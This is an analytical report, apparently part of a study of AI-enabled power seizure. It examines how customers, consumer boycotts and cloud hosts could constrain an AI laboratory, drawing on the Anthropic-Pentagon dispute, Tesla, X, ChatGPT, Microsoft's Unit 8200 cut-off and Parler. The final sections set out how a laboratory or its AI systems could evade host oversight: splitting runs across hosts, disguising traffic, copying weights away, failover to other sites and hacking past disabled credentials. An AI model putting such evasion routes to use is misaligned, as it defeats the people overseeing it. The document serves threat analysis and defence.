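Anthropic's sales grew throughout the dispute. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* reports Anthropic's early March run rate, which is its recent revenue scaled up to a year.

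| Date in 2026 | Run rate |
|---|---|
| 12 February | $14 billion |
| Early March | Almost $20 billion |
| 6 April | Over $30 billion |
| May | Over $47 billion |

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose by more than $10 billion between early March and 6 April, over sixty times the $150 million that Ramasamy expected to lose. Government contracts supply under 1% of the company's revenue.

These figures don't show how many customers left. Judge Lin's injunction came less than a month after the order and limited its effects, so Rao's worst case was never fully tested. Growth must also have hidden some departures, since Anthropic was short of computing power and could easily replace a customer. But a loss that a month's growth can offset is unlikely to frighten a company's leaders.

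Anthropic's conduct suggests that a partner's threat can fail to change a company's behavior. Amodei knew on 24 February what the government would do if he refused, and he refused two days later. The government had made an explicit threat with a deadline and then carried it out, but Anthropic kept its two limits. It did so out of principle, with vocal support from the public and from researchers at OpenAI and Google. An executive planning a coup would not have that support, but an ambitious leader may hold to a plan as firmly as Amodei held to his principles.

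The case is weaker evidence of how customers would treat a laboratory that attacked the state. In 2026 the government was punishing Anthropic, and the worried customers feared what the government would do next. During a seizure of power, customers would have much better reason to be appalled by the company, and many would surely leave on principle. But customers who act out of fear will follow whichever side seems able to hurt them, so a firm that dropped Claude in March 2026 because it feared the government might keep Claude during a coup by Anthropic that seemed likely to succeed.

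### The June export order

In June 2026 the administration issued an export order, and Anthropic responded by disabling two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. They lost access regardless of their contracts or how satisfied they were with Anthropic. No customer could have had this effect, because a customer can end only its own purchases.

*Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reported that Anthropic settled its latest dispute with the administration within the month, on 30 June. The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it. Company leaders in open revolt would not switch off their own models on a government order, so the government would have to direct its order to the cloud hosts. In February, Hegseth had tried to reach the hosts through a social media post that exceeded his legal powers. The hosts'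 lawyers would have much less to dispute in an order with sound legal authority.

Government officials who can stop a company's sales could do so because it was trying to take power, or equally because it refused to help them abuse their own power.

### What it costs to switch

Switching costs are the expense, repeated work and lost business involved in replacing a supplier. Microsoft (2026) described them in a court filing of 10 March that supported Anthropic's request to pause the designation. Microsoft builds Claude into some of the products it sells to the Pentagon. The company said that to remove Claude, contractors would have to find every product that contained it, redesign and rebuild those products, buy replacements, and confirm that the new versions still met their contracts. Some might have to ask the Pentagon to change the contract or grant a waiver. The Pentagon had given itself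 six months for the transition but had given its contractors no transition period.

According to Fortune, Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter aircraft and missiles, expected minimal effects because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models for any part of its work. A customer that already uses several models can send its requests to another one without rebuilding much.

A customer that handles secrets faces further delays in replacing a supplier. Anthropic's security clearance took 18 months of vetting, and the military and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it for operations. OpenAI could sign a contract in hours, but its models would still need approval before they could do the same work. The signing date of a replacement deal is therefore a poor guide to when the customer can do without the old supplier.

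Whether a customer leaves depends on how these costs compare with the danger of staying. Let S be the one-off cost of switching, V the value it loses by using its second choice, D the damage it would suffer if it stayed and the feared event happened, and q the chance that it gives to that event. Leaving pays when

q × D > S + V, which is the same as q > (S + V) ÷ D.

The numbers in this example are invented, and D is $20 million. A firm that has built everything on one model might face $2 million in switching costs and $1 million in lost value, so it should leave only if it thinks the danger is more than 15% likely. A firm with several suppliers might lose $500,000 in all, which lowers its threshold to 2.5%. Trump and Hegseth raised q for defence contractors in a single afternoon. A rumour that a laboratory's executives were plotting something would raise it far less, perhaps enough to make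 the firm with several suppliers leave but not the firm that relies on one model. Customers who use several laboratories are therefore more likely to act on an early warning, though each of them also matters less to any one laboratory.

### When the laboratory drops the customer

An AI company can also cut off its customers. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. SpaceX, whose AI subsidiary competes with OpenAI, had bought Cursor. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, about 76 days later. Cursor had to find other models or lose features its customers paid for, and it could not have harmed OpenAI as much by withholding anything in return.

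OpenAI gave its reasons openly and allowed time to adjust. A laboratory whose leaders were trying to take power would do neither, and most customers reach its models over a connection that it can close in minutes. The difficulty of switching, which makes a bank or a hospital slow to leave, would then let the company threaten it. A bank that criticised the company, or stopped paying it at the government's request, could lose its loan-processing systems the same day.

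Government bodies that run their own copies of a model are better protected from retaliation if they drop the supplier. Anthropic can't shut down the copies of Claude Gov that it has delivered to the Pentagon, so it could not have retaliated by switching them off in February, and the Pentagon could phase out Claude at its own pace. A delivered copy would still carry any hidden loyalty trained into the model.

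## Tesla, X and ChatGPT, and public backlash to technology leaders' politics

A single consumer has almost no leverage over a company, but large numbers of buyers have left technology companies over their leaders' political conduct at least three times since 2022. Car buyers turned away from Tesla, and advertisers left the social network X, formerly Twitter, because of Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and controls X. In early 2026, many people deleted ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. None of these episodes involved an attempt to seize state power, so they are only a rough guide to how the public would respond to one. They are better evidence of how fast sales fall when buyers are angry and whether the person in charge gives way.

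### How many buyers Tesla lost

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022, laid off much of its staff and relaxed its rules on extremist posts. He gave about $300 million to Republican candidates in the 2024 election and then led the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (2025), by the Yale economists Gillingham, Kotchen and two colleagues, estimates how these actions affected Tesla's US sales. It cites NBC polls in which the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025. Democrats had been much more likely than Republicans to buy a Tesla, so Musk was alienating the company's best customers.

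A fall in Tesla's sales after October 2022 would be weak evidence that Musk drove buyers away, because Tesla's models were ageing and its rivals were selling more electric cars. The economists therefore looked at where sales fell, matching monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid cars in each county from March 2020 to April 2025 with the county's share of Democratic votes. If buyers left because the cars were dated, sales should have fallen at similar rates in Democratic and Republican counties. A larger fall in Democratic counties would make Musk a likely reason.

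This comparison works only if demand for Teslas was growing at the same rate in both kinds of county before October 2022, but it was growing faster in Democratic ones. The economists dealt with this in two ways.

The simpler method assumed that the old trend would have continued in a straight line. It compared an imaginary county where everyone votes Democratic with one where everyone votes Republican. The gap between their monthly Tesla registrations, per 10,000 vehicles on the road, widened by about 0.15 a month until October 2022, then narrowed by about 0.05 a month. The Musk effect is the difference between these two trends, about 0.2 a month. The trend for other makers' electric and hybrid cars changed by almost exactly the same amount in the opposite direction, so nearly every buyer Tesla lost bought a rival's car.

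The other method compares Tesla's sales with those of the rival cars in the same county. Before October 2022, the sales gap had changed similarly in Democratic and Republican counties, so the economists did not need to assume a straight-line trend. But a buyer who switches from Tesla to a rival lowers Tesla's sales by one and raises the rival's by one, which changes the gap by two, so they halved the result. The two methods gave similar answers.

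| October 2022 to April 2025 | Extending the old trend | Comparing Tesla with rival cars |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla sales lost | 1.02 million | 1.26 million |
| Loss as a share of Teslas actually sold | 67% | 83% |
| Extra sales for rivals' electric and hybrid cars | 17% | 22% |

Industry analysts doubted that the effect was so large. Tesla's best year in the United States was 2023, when it sold about 671,000 cars, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). The study's figures imply that without Musk's politics Tesla would have sold about a million cars a year, roughly 50% to 60% more than that record. Gillingham replied that Tesla had planned for even higher sales and was building the capacity when demand flattened.

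The working paper has not been peer reviewed. It measures only the difference between the parties, so the economists had to assume that Republicans did not react to Musk at all. They checked this against a YouGov survey and concluded that the assumption could make their estimate about 8% too low or 5% too high. A bigger problem is that rivals were expanding their electric ranges in the same months. If the new cars appealed more to Democrats than to Republicans, both of the paper's methods would wrongly attribute to Musk the sales that Tesla lost to those rivals. The estimate of a million lost sales is therefore probably towards the high end, though even a third of that would be more than 300,000 cars.

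Tesla's lost sales built up slowly. On the straight-line estimate, the all-Democratic county was buying about 0.2 fewer Teslas per 10,000 vehicles after one month and nearly 6 fewer after thirty months. A straight line can't show a sudden drop, but the comparison with rival cars also shows a gradual decline, which steepened in late 2024 as Musk grew close to Trump's campaign. Most people buy a car only once in several years, so although some angry owners put bumper stickers on their Teslas, they had no purchase to withhold until then. A similar boycott would have barely begun by the end of a 30-day attempt to seize power.

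### Tesla's investors and Musk's politics

Tesla delivered 1.64 million cars worldwide in 2025, down 9% from 1.79 million in 2024, according to CBS News' *Tesla no longer world's biggest EV maker after its sales drop* (2026). Deliveries fell for the second year in a row, and the Chinese maker BYD overtook Tesla. Analysts blamed competition and the end of an American tax credit as well as the backlash to Elon Musk's politics. Yet Tesla's shares closed at a record $489.88 on 16 December 2025, according to figures in Dow Jones' *Tesla Up Nearly 13%, on Pace for Largest Percent Increase* (2026). A month earlier, shareholders had approved a pay package that could bring Musk about $1 trillion in shares.

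Tesla's share price depends heavily on what investors expect from its robotaxis, robots and AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Tesla Q3 Deliveries Beat Estimates At 486,532 Vehicles, Europe Demand Recovers* (2026). In early December 2026 the company was worth about $1.62 trillion, or 451 times its yearly profit. At an assumed price of $40,000 per car, the million or more lost sales would have cost Tesla $41 billion to $50 billion in revenue over two and a half years, only part of which would have been profit. Investors who bought the shares because of the robots could overlook that loss. They may treat a frontier AI company the same way, since they also buy its shares for what it might do later.

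Sales partly recovered in 2026. Tesla delivered 486,532 cars in the third quarter, 2% fewer than a year earlier but well above forecasts, and its registrations in the European Union rose by about two-thirds between January and August. AutoSpies' *The Tesla Numbers Are In* (2026) estimates that its American sales were still down by 19.7% in the third quarter, though buyers a year earlier had been rushing to claim the tax credit before it expired. Tesla still outsold all other electric brands in the country combined. Musk had not become less partisan, so either European anger had faded or it had never caused much of the fall in sales.

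The clearest sign of politics affecting Tesla's share price came in November 2026 and had little to do with boycotts. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and two days later Tesla's shares fell 10.8% in a day, although the company had announced nothing. *Tesla Aktienanalyse* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, attributes the fall to Musk's closeness to power having turned from an advantage into a risk. This is one interpretation, and the shares are volatile. By 12 November the price was back within about a dollar of its election-day level. If that interpretation is right, investors had been paying extra for Musk's political influence and marked the shares down when his allies lost. Such investors would do little to restrain a leader who was gaining power.

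Musk stepped back from politics for a time. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla investors pleaded with him early in 2025 to leave his government role. In April, after Tesla announced a 71% fall in quarterly profit, he said he would cut his government work to a day or two a week. His temporary appointment was due to end within weeks anyway, so it is hard to know how much the sales figures influenced him. In May he said he would spend less on politics because "I think I've done enough".

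Musk's political retreat lasted about a year. Between July and October 2026 he gave more than $276 million to Republican groups, making him the biggest known donor in the midterm elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026). The donations were less than 0.03% of his fortune, which was then about $1 trillion.

### X after the advertisers left

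Advertisers can leave faster than car buyers because they book space for short periods and can spend the money elsewhere the next day. General Motors paused its advertising on Twitter the day after Musk took over, and Volkswagen and Pfizer followed within about a week. In July 2023 Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Advertising had provided about 90% of Twitter's revenue before he bought it, so the company had lost roughly 45% of its revenue in nine months. Companies left mainly over X's lax moderation of hate speech, according to Engadget's *Judge tosses out X's advertiser boycott lawsuit*.

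More advertisers left X in November 2023, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. IBM, Apple and Disney paused their advertising within days. In New York at the end of that month, Musk apologised for the post but told the departing advertisers, with an obscenity, that he would not let them blackmail him with money. He also said the boycott would kill the company.

X survived, partly because Musk had cut its staff from nearly 8,000 to about 1,500, which greatly reduced its costs. Anthropic could not easily do the same, because most of its costs are committed payments for compute. Musk had also taken X private, so no public shareholders could sell in protest, and he could draw on his wealth from Tesla and SpaceX. In March 2025 his AI company, xAI, bought X in a deal that valued it at $33 billion after debts, compared with the $44 billion he had paid. Musk controlled both companies, so no independent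 buyer had agreed to the valuation, and the real loss may have been larger.

Some advertisers later returned to X. In early 2025, the press reported that Amazon was increasing its spending there and Apple was resuming its own. Fear may have brought some of them back, because by then X was suing companies that had left and Musk was one of the most powerful people in Washington. The advertisers' withdrawal had cost Musk billions and led him to apologize for one post, but X's moderation had not become noticeably stricter.

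### Why competition law makes it risky to leave together

In August 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, a group the federation had set up, through which advertisers agreed on standards for the sites where their advertisements appeared. X's complaint, quoted in Mealey's *Judge Tosses X Corp. Suit Alleging Advertisers Engaged In Illegal Group Boycott* (2026), claimed that the alliance's members had withdrawn their advertising "abruptly and in lockstep". Two days after X sued, the alliance halted its activities because it could not afford to fight the case, according to Webster's *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down* (2024). X widened the suit in February 2025, and the defendants eventually included Mars, Nestlé, Lego and Shell.

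American law lets any company stop buying from any other, and many companies may leave in the same week if each decides independently. But courts can treat an agreement among competitors to refuse business to someone as an illegal group boycott, and a victim who wins can claim three times its losses. This makes the assurance problem much harder to solve. Partners who are afraid to leave alone could promise each other to leave together, but that promise is the evidence a plaintiff would need.

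On 26 March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's suit and barred X from bringing the same claims again (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). Competition law protects competition, and X's lost revenue did not by itself prove harm to it. X had not claimed that the boycott would help a rival social network "corner" the market, as the judge put it (Legal Reader, *Federal Court Dismisses Twitter Lawsuit Against Jaded Advertisers*, 2026). A court in the same district also dismissed a similar suit against advertisers by the video site Rumble.

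The advertisers won in court after almost twenty months, but within the first two days they had lost the body through which they coordinated. Regulators have also made joint action harder. In June 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on condition that it did not join others in steering advertising away from publishers because of their politics.

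Cloud hosts that agreed with each other to cut off a laboratory would be in a weaker legal position than X's advertisers. Mars and Lego don't run social networks, so they had no rival product to protect. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell their own AI models, so the laboratory could plausibly claim that they wanted to remove a competitor. During an open attempt to seize power, the hosts would have an excellent defence, and few executives would worry about being sued. The law matters more in the year or two beforehand, when the evidence is worrying but inconclusive. The hosts' lawyers would then probably advise them not to discuss the laboratory with each other at all. A government order would remove most of the legal risk.

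### The campaign against ChatGPT

OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026 set off calls for a boycott that weekend. The main source of figures on their effect is a post by Kara Lee of the market-research firm Sensor Tower, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026). Lee estimated that the number of Americans who deleted ChatGPT nearly quadrupled from Friday to Saturday. The table gives some of her other American figures, each as a change from the day before.

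| Measure | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | −13% | −5% |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT | +775% | +100% |
| Claude daily users | +5% | +8% |

Claude reached first place in Apple's American app store on the Saturday, up from 124th a month earlier. On the Monday, Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time.

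The damage was probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Many people use ChatGPT for work or school, so some of the fall from Friday to Saturday was the usual weekend drop. Compared with Monday 23 February, ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were down by only 2%. Worldwide, they rose by 3% on Monday 2 March, and ChatGPT's audience on phones was still 60 times Claude's. Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and Lee gives no count of cancellations. Subscribers who cancel usually keep access until the end of the month they have paid for, so OpenAI would have lost the revenue gradually over the following weeks. Lee's figures end on 3 March, when deletions were still rising, so they don't show how long the boycott lasted.

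OpenAI partly changed course within days. It reopened the agreement and added wording against using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, but it kept the contract. This was the quickest and smallest concession in the three episodes. Altman may have been responding to his staff as much as to his users, since researchers at OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits. He could have refused, because OpenAI's business did not depend on a few days of lost downloads. He seems to have preferred changing the contract's wording to arguing with his customers.

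### Ordinary leaders and determined owners

Most chief executives are more like Altman than Musk. A board can replace a hired leader if customers leave, and even a founder without a majority of the votes can be forced out, as Travis Kalanick was at Uber. Tesla's rivals gained almost one sale for every sale it lost, so a leader who drives buyers away also strengthens the company's competitors. The Yale economists treat Tesla's lost sales as a warning to other executives, and quote "Republicans buy sneakers, too," the basketball player Michael Jordan's explanation for staying out of an election.

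The known cases probably make consumer pressure look weaker than it is, because chief executives who keep quiet for fear of losing sales don't appear in the news and can't be counted. Musk is the best-known case because he went ahead anyway, and the Yale economists themselves call him an extreme example. Thousands of other executives may have learned from his losses.

But a leader who could seriously consider seizing a state is unlikely to be an ordinary executive, and some of Musk's protections are common at frontier AI companies. Anthropic's founders can't be outvoted, and the company earns little from subscriptions and has enough cash to outlast a long boycott. OpenAI is more exposed to backlash because it earns far more from subscriptions and Altman has no controlling block of votes.

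Anger at a technology leader's politics also comes mostly from the opposing side. While Democrats were turning against Musk, the share of Republicans with a positive view of him rose from 30% to 75%. Republicans don't seem to have bought more Teslas as a result, but most were never likely to buy an electric car. Chatbots, by contrast, are cheap, and people of every party use them. A laboratory that took power in the name of one political faction might keep that faction's subscriptions and even gain more, as Anthropic gained subscribers when its supporters signed up for Claude.

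Musk's donations in 2026 suggest that a leader can also respond to public anger by becoming less visible. He spent almost as much on the midterms as he had on the 2024 election. But he no longer appeared on stage at rallies, and the public learned about most of the money only when a newspaper reported it in October. The Los Angeles Times does not explain why he became less visible, and he may have had several reasons, but a lower profile would be a sensible response to the Tesla boycott because buyers can only punish conduct they know about.

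## Microsoft's 2025 cut-off of an Israeli military unit and what cloud hosts can see

Microsoft says it did not know that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing surveillance recordings on its servers until journalists reported it in August 2025. Yet a cloud host should know more about a company's conduct than the company's customers do, since the work runs on the host's machines.

### From the first reports to the cut-off

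Unit 8200 is Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate area in Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, the unit used it to store recordings of phone calls by millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft had expected to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from the partnership over five years. The company replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity.

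Earlier in 2025, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* had reported that dozens of Israeli military units, including Unit 8200, were buying Azure services. According to a May article in Fortune, the Associated Press had reported in February that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe and translate material from mass surveillance.

| Date | Event |
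|---|---|
| February 2025 | The Associated Press reports on surveillance material in Azure |
| 15 May | Microsoft says that it has found no breach of its terms |
| 6 August | The Guardian and its partners report the call recordings |
| Early August | The unit reportedly moves the recordings out of the Netherlands |
| 15 August | Microsoft announces a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling |
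| 25 September | Microsoft announces that it has disabled services to the unit |
| June 2026 | Microsoft publishes its final report |

Microsoft cut off the Israeli military unit 50 days after the Guardian's report and about seven months after the Associated Press's. For the May statement, Microsoft (2025) interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm. It conceded that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

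The second review did not examine the recordings either. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not open customers' content in this type of investigation. The reviewers read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled specified subscriptions. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose outside sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

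By then the recordings were probably no longer on Microsoft's servers. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report republished by the Irish Examiner, put them at up to 8,000 terabytes and said the unit appeared to have moved them within days of the August story. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud, and neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. The ministry is still a Microsoft customer, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

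Privacy promises explain only part of the delay. Microsoft presumably held the same billing records in May as in August, but by August it also had a precise allegation, so reviewers knew where to look. Some of its staff may also have understood what they were hosting. An Israeli intelligence source told the August investigation that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of room for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft denies that its leaders knew. The head of the subsidiary left in 2026 after an internal investigation, and The Decoder (2026) cites the Guardian's report that investigators also asked whether Israeli employees felt torn between Microsoft and the military. An AI laboratory's host may likewise have local staff who know a good deal about the laboratory's work but are too close to the laboratory to report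 it.

In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that human rights laws in Europe could lead courts to order hosts to restrict their services to Israel. The unit went ahead anyway. Sariel badly wanted the storage, and when Microsoft, rather than a court, cut the unit off, moving the data elsewhere seems to have caused it little difficulty.

### Parler and the speed of a willing host

Amazon acted much faster against Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Parler allegedly had 15 million accounts and moderated them lightly. Amazon had told Parler several times that users' posts broke Amazon's rules, according to *Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog. A crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and Parler went offline on 10 January. Even if Amazon gave notice on the day of the riot, Parler had at most four days to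 prepare.

Parler sued, claiming that Amazon had breached their contract and competition law. On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She did not dismiss the claims, but found that Parler had "fallen far short" of what an emergency order requires, according to Justia's summary of *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021). The site still had only a bare-bones page on a Russian-owned service, Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*. A customer that disputes a cut-off therefore stays offline during the dispute, at least until a judge steps in.

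Parler came back online on 15 February, 36 days after it went offline (The New York Times, 2021). Its new host was SkySilk, a small company in Los Angeles, whose chief executive defended "the right to private judgment" (quoted in Turton, 2021, *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk*). Users' older posts did not return, according to SiliconANGLE's *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host* (2021).

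Amazon could move quickly against Parler because the posts were public, so nobody had to open a customer's files, and a riot had just shown that the posts mattered. Unit 8200's recordings were secret, and Microsoft acted only after journalists had reported on them and lawyers had reviewed the matter. A laboratory's covert preparations to seize power would be much more like the recordings than the posts.

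Both hosts also dropped customers they could easily afford to lose. The Israeli unit was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Microsoft over five years, while Anthropic has committed at least $44.9 billion, more than forty times as much. Neither case is evidence of how a host behaves when the customer accounts for a large part of its future sales.

### What a host can see of a tenant that trains AI

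The host's bill is the simplest record. It shows how many chips a laboratory rented, of what kind, where and for how long. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that hosts can convert these chip-hours into the total number of calculations, which is the usual measure of a training run's size:

calculations = chips × seconds × calculations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved.

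Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory uses 50,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and the laboratory reaches 40% of that speed. The chips run for 50,000 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds and do about 10²⁶ calculations. The host knows exactly how many chips the laboratory used, how long they ran, and their maximum speed. It has to estimate what percentage of that speed they reached, which is harder if it can't read the chips' performance counters.

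Operators also already monitor the physical behaviour of the machines to find faults and keep the building cool. When thousands of chips train a large model together, each works on a slice of the data, then they exchange results, adjust the model and start again. Their power draw therefore tends to rise and fall in step, and the traffic between them is heavy and regular. Chips that answer users' questions work in much smaller groups, send their answers out of the building, and are busier when people are awake.

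| Signal | What the host can infer | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Size and length of the work | What the work is for |
| Chip activity | Whether the chips are busy, idle or failing | Which model is running |
| Power draw | Whether thousands of chips work in step | What they are learning |
| Traffic between chips | Probably training, or probably serving users | The data that the chips exchange |
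| Traffic leaving the site | Volume, timing and network destinations | The contents, if encrypted |

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judge that hosts could probably develop ways to tell large-scale training from everyday use and to measure the compute consumed. However, they list customers who disguise one kind of work as another as an unsolved problem. A laboratory could do that by splitting a run among several hosts or adding pointless traffic, though this would slow the run somewhat.

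Even from an honest reading, a host could learn little about a seizure of power. The dangerous stage would probably involve many copies of a model doing research, hacking or planning inside the company. To a host, this would look like serving customers, except that unusually little traffic would leave the building. It would also look like ordinary AI research, in which models generate huge numbers of practice answers and learn from the good ones. A large share of internal work would not stand out either, since research and internal use already take most of Anthropic's compute. A host might notice attacks launched from its own network, because hosts watch for such traffic to protect their other customers, but by then the attempt would be under way.

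### Encryption, and promises not to look

A host normally can't see a laboratory's training data, its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the purpose of a run. Heim and colleagues say that, without direct access to the customer's code and data, nobody can currently verify what data went into a model or whether its developer ran a particular safety test.

Sometimes only a promise keeps a cloud host from looking at a customer's data. If a laboratory rents ordinary virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on the host's hardware, the host's engineers could in principle copy the memory while the model is running. They don't, because customers would leave a cloud that read their files, a commercial reason Smith gave along with the ethical one. The promise matters even more to an AI laboratory, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build competing models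 and the weights are the laboratory's most valuable secret. A host that offered to inspect a model for public safety would struggle to convince anyone that safety was its only reason.

Confidential computing backs the promise with a technical barrier. Most clouds encrypt data on disk and in transit, but a processor ordinarily has to decrypt data to work on it. With confidential computing, the processor keeps the data in protected memory that the machine's owner can't read. Before the customer hands over its decryption key, the processor produces a signed statement of what software it is running, and the customer checks that nobody has altered that software. The host can still see the bill, the electricity use and the volume of traffic. It can also cut off the service, since encryption only prevents it from reading the data.

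Heim and colleagues hope to use the same technique to give the host information. A laboratory could let the protected processor certify a fact about a run, such as that it used only approved data or that a safety test took place, without showing the host anything else. This would need further research and either the laboratory's agreement or a law. The processor could certify only facts that someone had thought to ask about. Nobody yet has a reliable test for a hidden loyalty, so a processor could not currently certify its absence.

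### Hosts as intermediaries for the state

Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud hosts do something similar for customers whose use of compute passes a threshold, an idea they credit partly to Microsoft. Hosts would report customers who fit a high-risk profile to the US government.

Heim and colleagues developed this into the fullest account of what hosts could do, in which hosts have four roles. A host already protects its customers' models from theft. It could also record how much compute each customer uses, check that customers' activities match what they have reported, and restrict or stop service to those who break the rules. For example, it could refuse to run an unlicensed model or disable a system that spreads like a computer worm. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to companies that own their data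 centres, so that an AI company can't avoid them by calling its use internal.

Checking the customer's identity would not have helped with Unit 8200, because Microsoft already knew who the unit was but not what it was using the service for. Identity checks would not help with Anthropic or OpenAI either, since their names are on the contracts. The verifying role would matter far more, but it is the least developed of the four.

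The law has moved little in this direction. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 led the Commerce Department to propose that American hosts identify foreign customers and report when they trained very capable models. The order required nothing comparable for American laboratories, a gap that Heim and colleagues wanted to fill, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act places its duties mainly on the companies that develop and use AI systems. A laboratory's hosts can still act voluntarily, but none of the five steps that Microsoft listed in June 2026 gives it a new technical view of what a customer is doing. Microsoft promised closer scrutiny before it signs national-security contracts, a new review of security clearances abroad, periodic policy reviews, more guidance for staff, and an anonymous channel for them to report misuse. That channel could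 well have brought the recordings to light sooner, if local staff had guessed what they were.

Two obstacles would remain even with the tools in place. First, a laboratory could divide its work among four hosts so that each saw only a quarter of it, and Egan and Heim say that hosts would have to cooperate to prevent such evasion. They also ask the government to explain what competition law allows hosts to tell each other. Companies that coordinate risk lawsuits like the one X brought against advertisers. Second, a government that can see and stop every large run might misuse that power, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge. The Pentagon's attempt in February 2026 to separate Anthropic from its hosts would give a laboratory a decent argument for resisting such a scheme.

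### How a cut-off would work

A host could stop a laboratory at three levels.

1. Credentials. The host disables the accounts and keys through which the laboratory starts machines and reaches its files. This takes minutes and can be selective. Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli ministry's subscriptions and left its cybersecurity services running.
2. Network. The host disconnects the laboratory's machines from the outside. This works even where the laboratory manages the machines itself and the host's account controls don't reach inside them. Programs may go on running, but they can't serve anyone, receive orders or attack anything beyond the building.
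3. Power. The host, or whoever operates the site, switches off the racks. Everything stops and the laboratory loses any unsaved work.

Controls at the lower levels are less selective but harder to resist. A laboratory whose AI systems hack better than the best humans might get around disabled credentials, and perhaps network controls too. It would find it much harder to stop a technician from opening a circuit breaker by hand.

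A cloud host can withdraw its support from a laboratory faster than any other partner can. An investor's refusal takes effect at the next funding round and a subscriber's at the end of the month, while chips that a laboratory already holds keep running even if their maker objects. Writing about exports, Egan and Heim note that nobody can take back a chip after selling it abroad, but a host can shut off remote access at any stage. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded from the Unit 8200 case that companies as well as governments now hold "kill switches" over state programmes.

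Once a host has decided to cut off a customer, it can therefore do so within minutes. In both cases, nearly all the delay came before the decision. Amazon took at most four days after the riot, and Microsoft took 50 after a detailed report. In the invented 30-day attempt used earlier to illustrate the timing, a host acting at Amazon's pace would have weeks to spare, but one acting at Microsoft's would be about three weeks too late, even if a newspaper exposed the plot on the first day. A host would surely act faster against an open attempt. But it would also have to check whether the contract gives grounds for suspension, and a host that hasn't worked through that question in advance would have to settle it during the attempt.

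### What blunts a cut-off

A warning gives the tenant time to move its data. Copying 8,000 terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second line takes about a week, which fits the report that Unit 8200 emptied its storage within days. An AI laboratory's essential files are far smaller. If a large model's weights take up 10 terabytes (an assumed but plausible size), the same line can copy them in about 13 minutes. A host that investigates openly for six weeks, as Microsoft did, should expect the laboratory to have copies of its models elsewhere by the end.

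Copies still need chips to run on, which gives a host more leverage over a frontier laboratory than Microsoft had over Unit 8200. The unit mainly needed disk space, which any large cloud sells. A frontier laboratory would need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are seldom available at short notice. Even Parler, which needed only ordinary servers, was offline for five weeks because it had to find a company willing to host it.

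That protection weakens if the laboratory already has several hosts. Companies that run models for millions of people build software that shifts work to another site when one fails, and it works equally well when a host cuts off service. Losing one host would then slow the laboratory down but not stop it.

When a data centre serves a single laboratory, the laboratory may run its own software on every machine and leave the operator in charge of only the doors, cooling and power supply. The operator then sees less of what the laboratory does. It can still cut the power, but doing so would probably ruin it if the laboratory is its only large customer. A laboratory that also owned the building and employed the technicians would no longer depend on an operator, though it would still need the electricity company.

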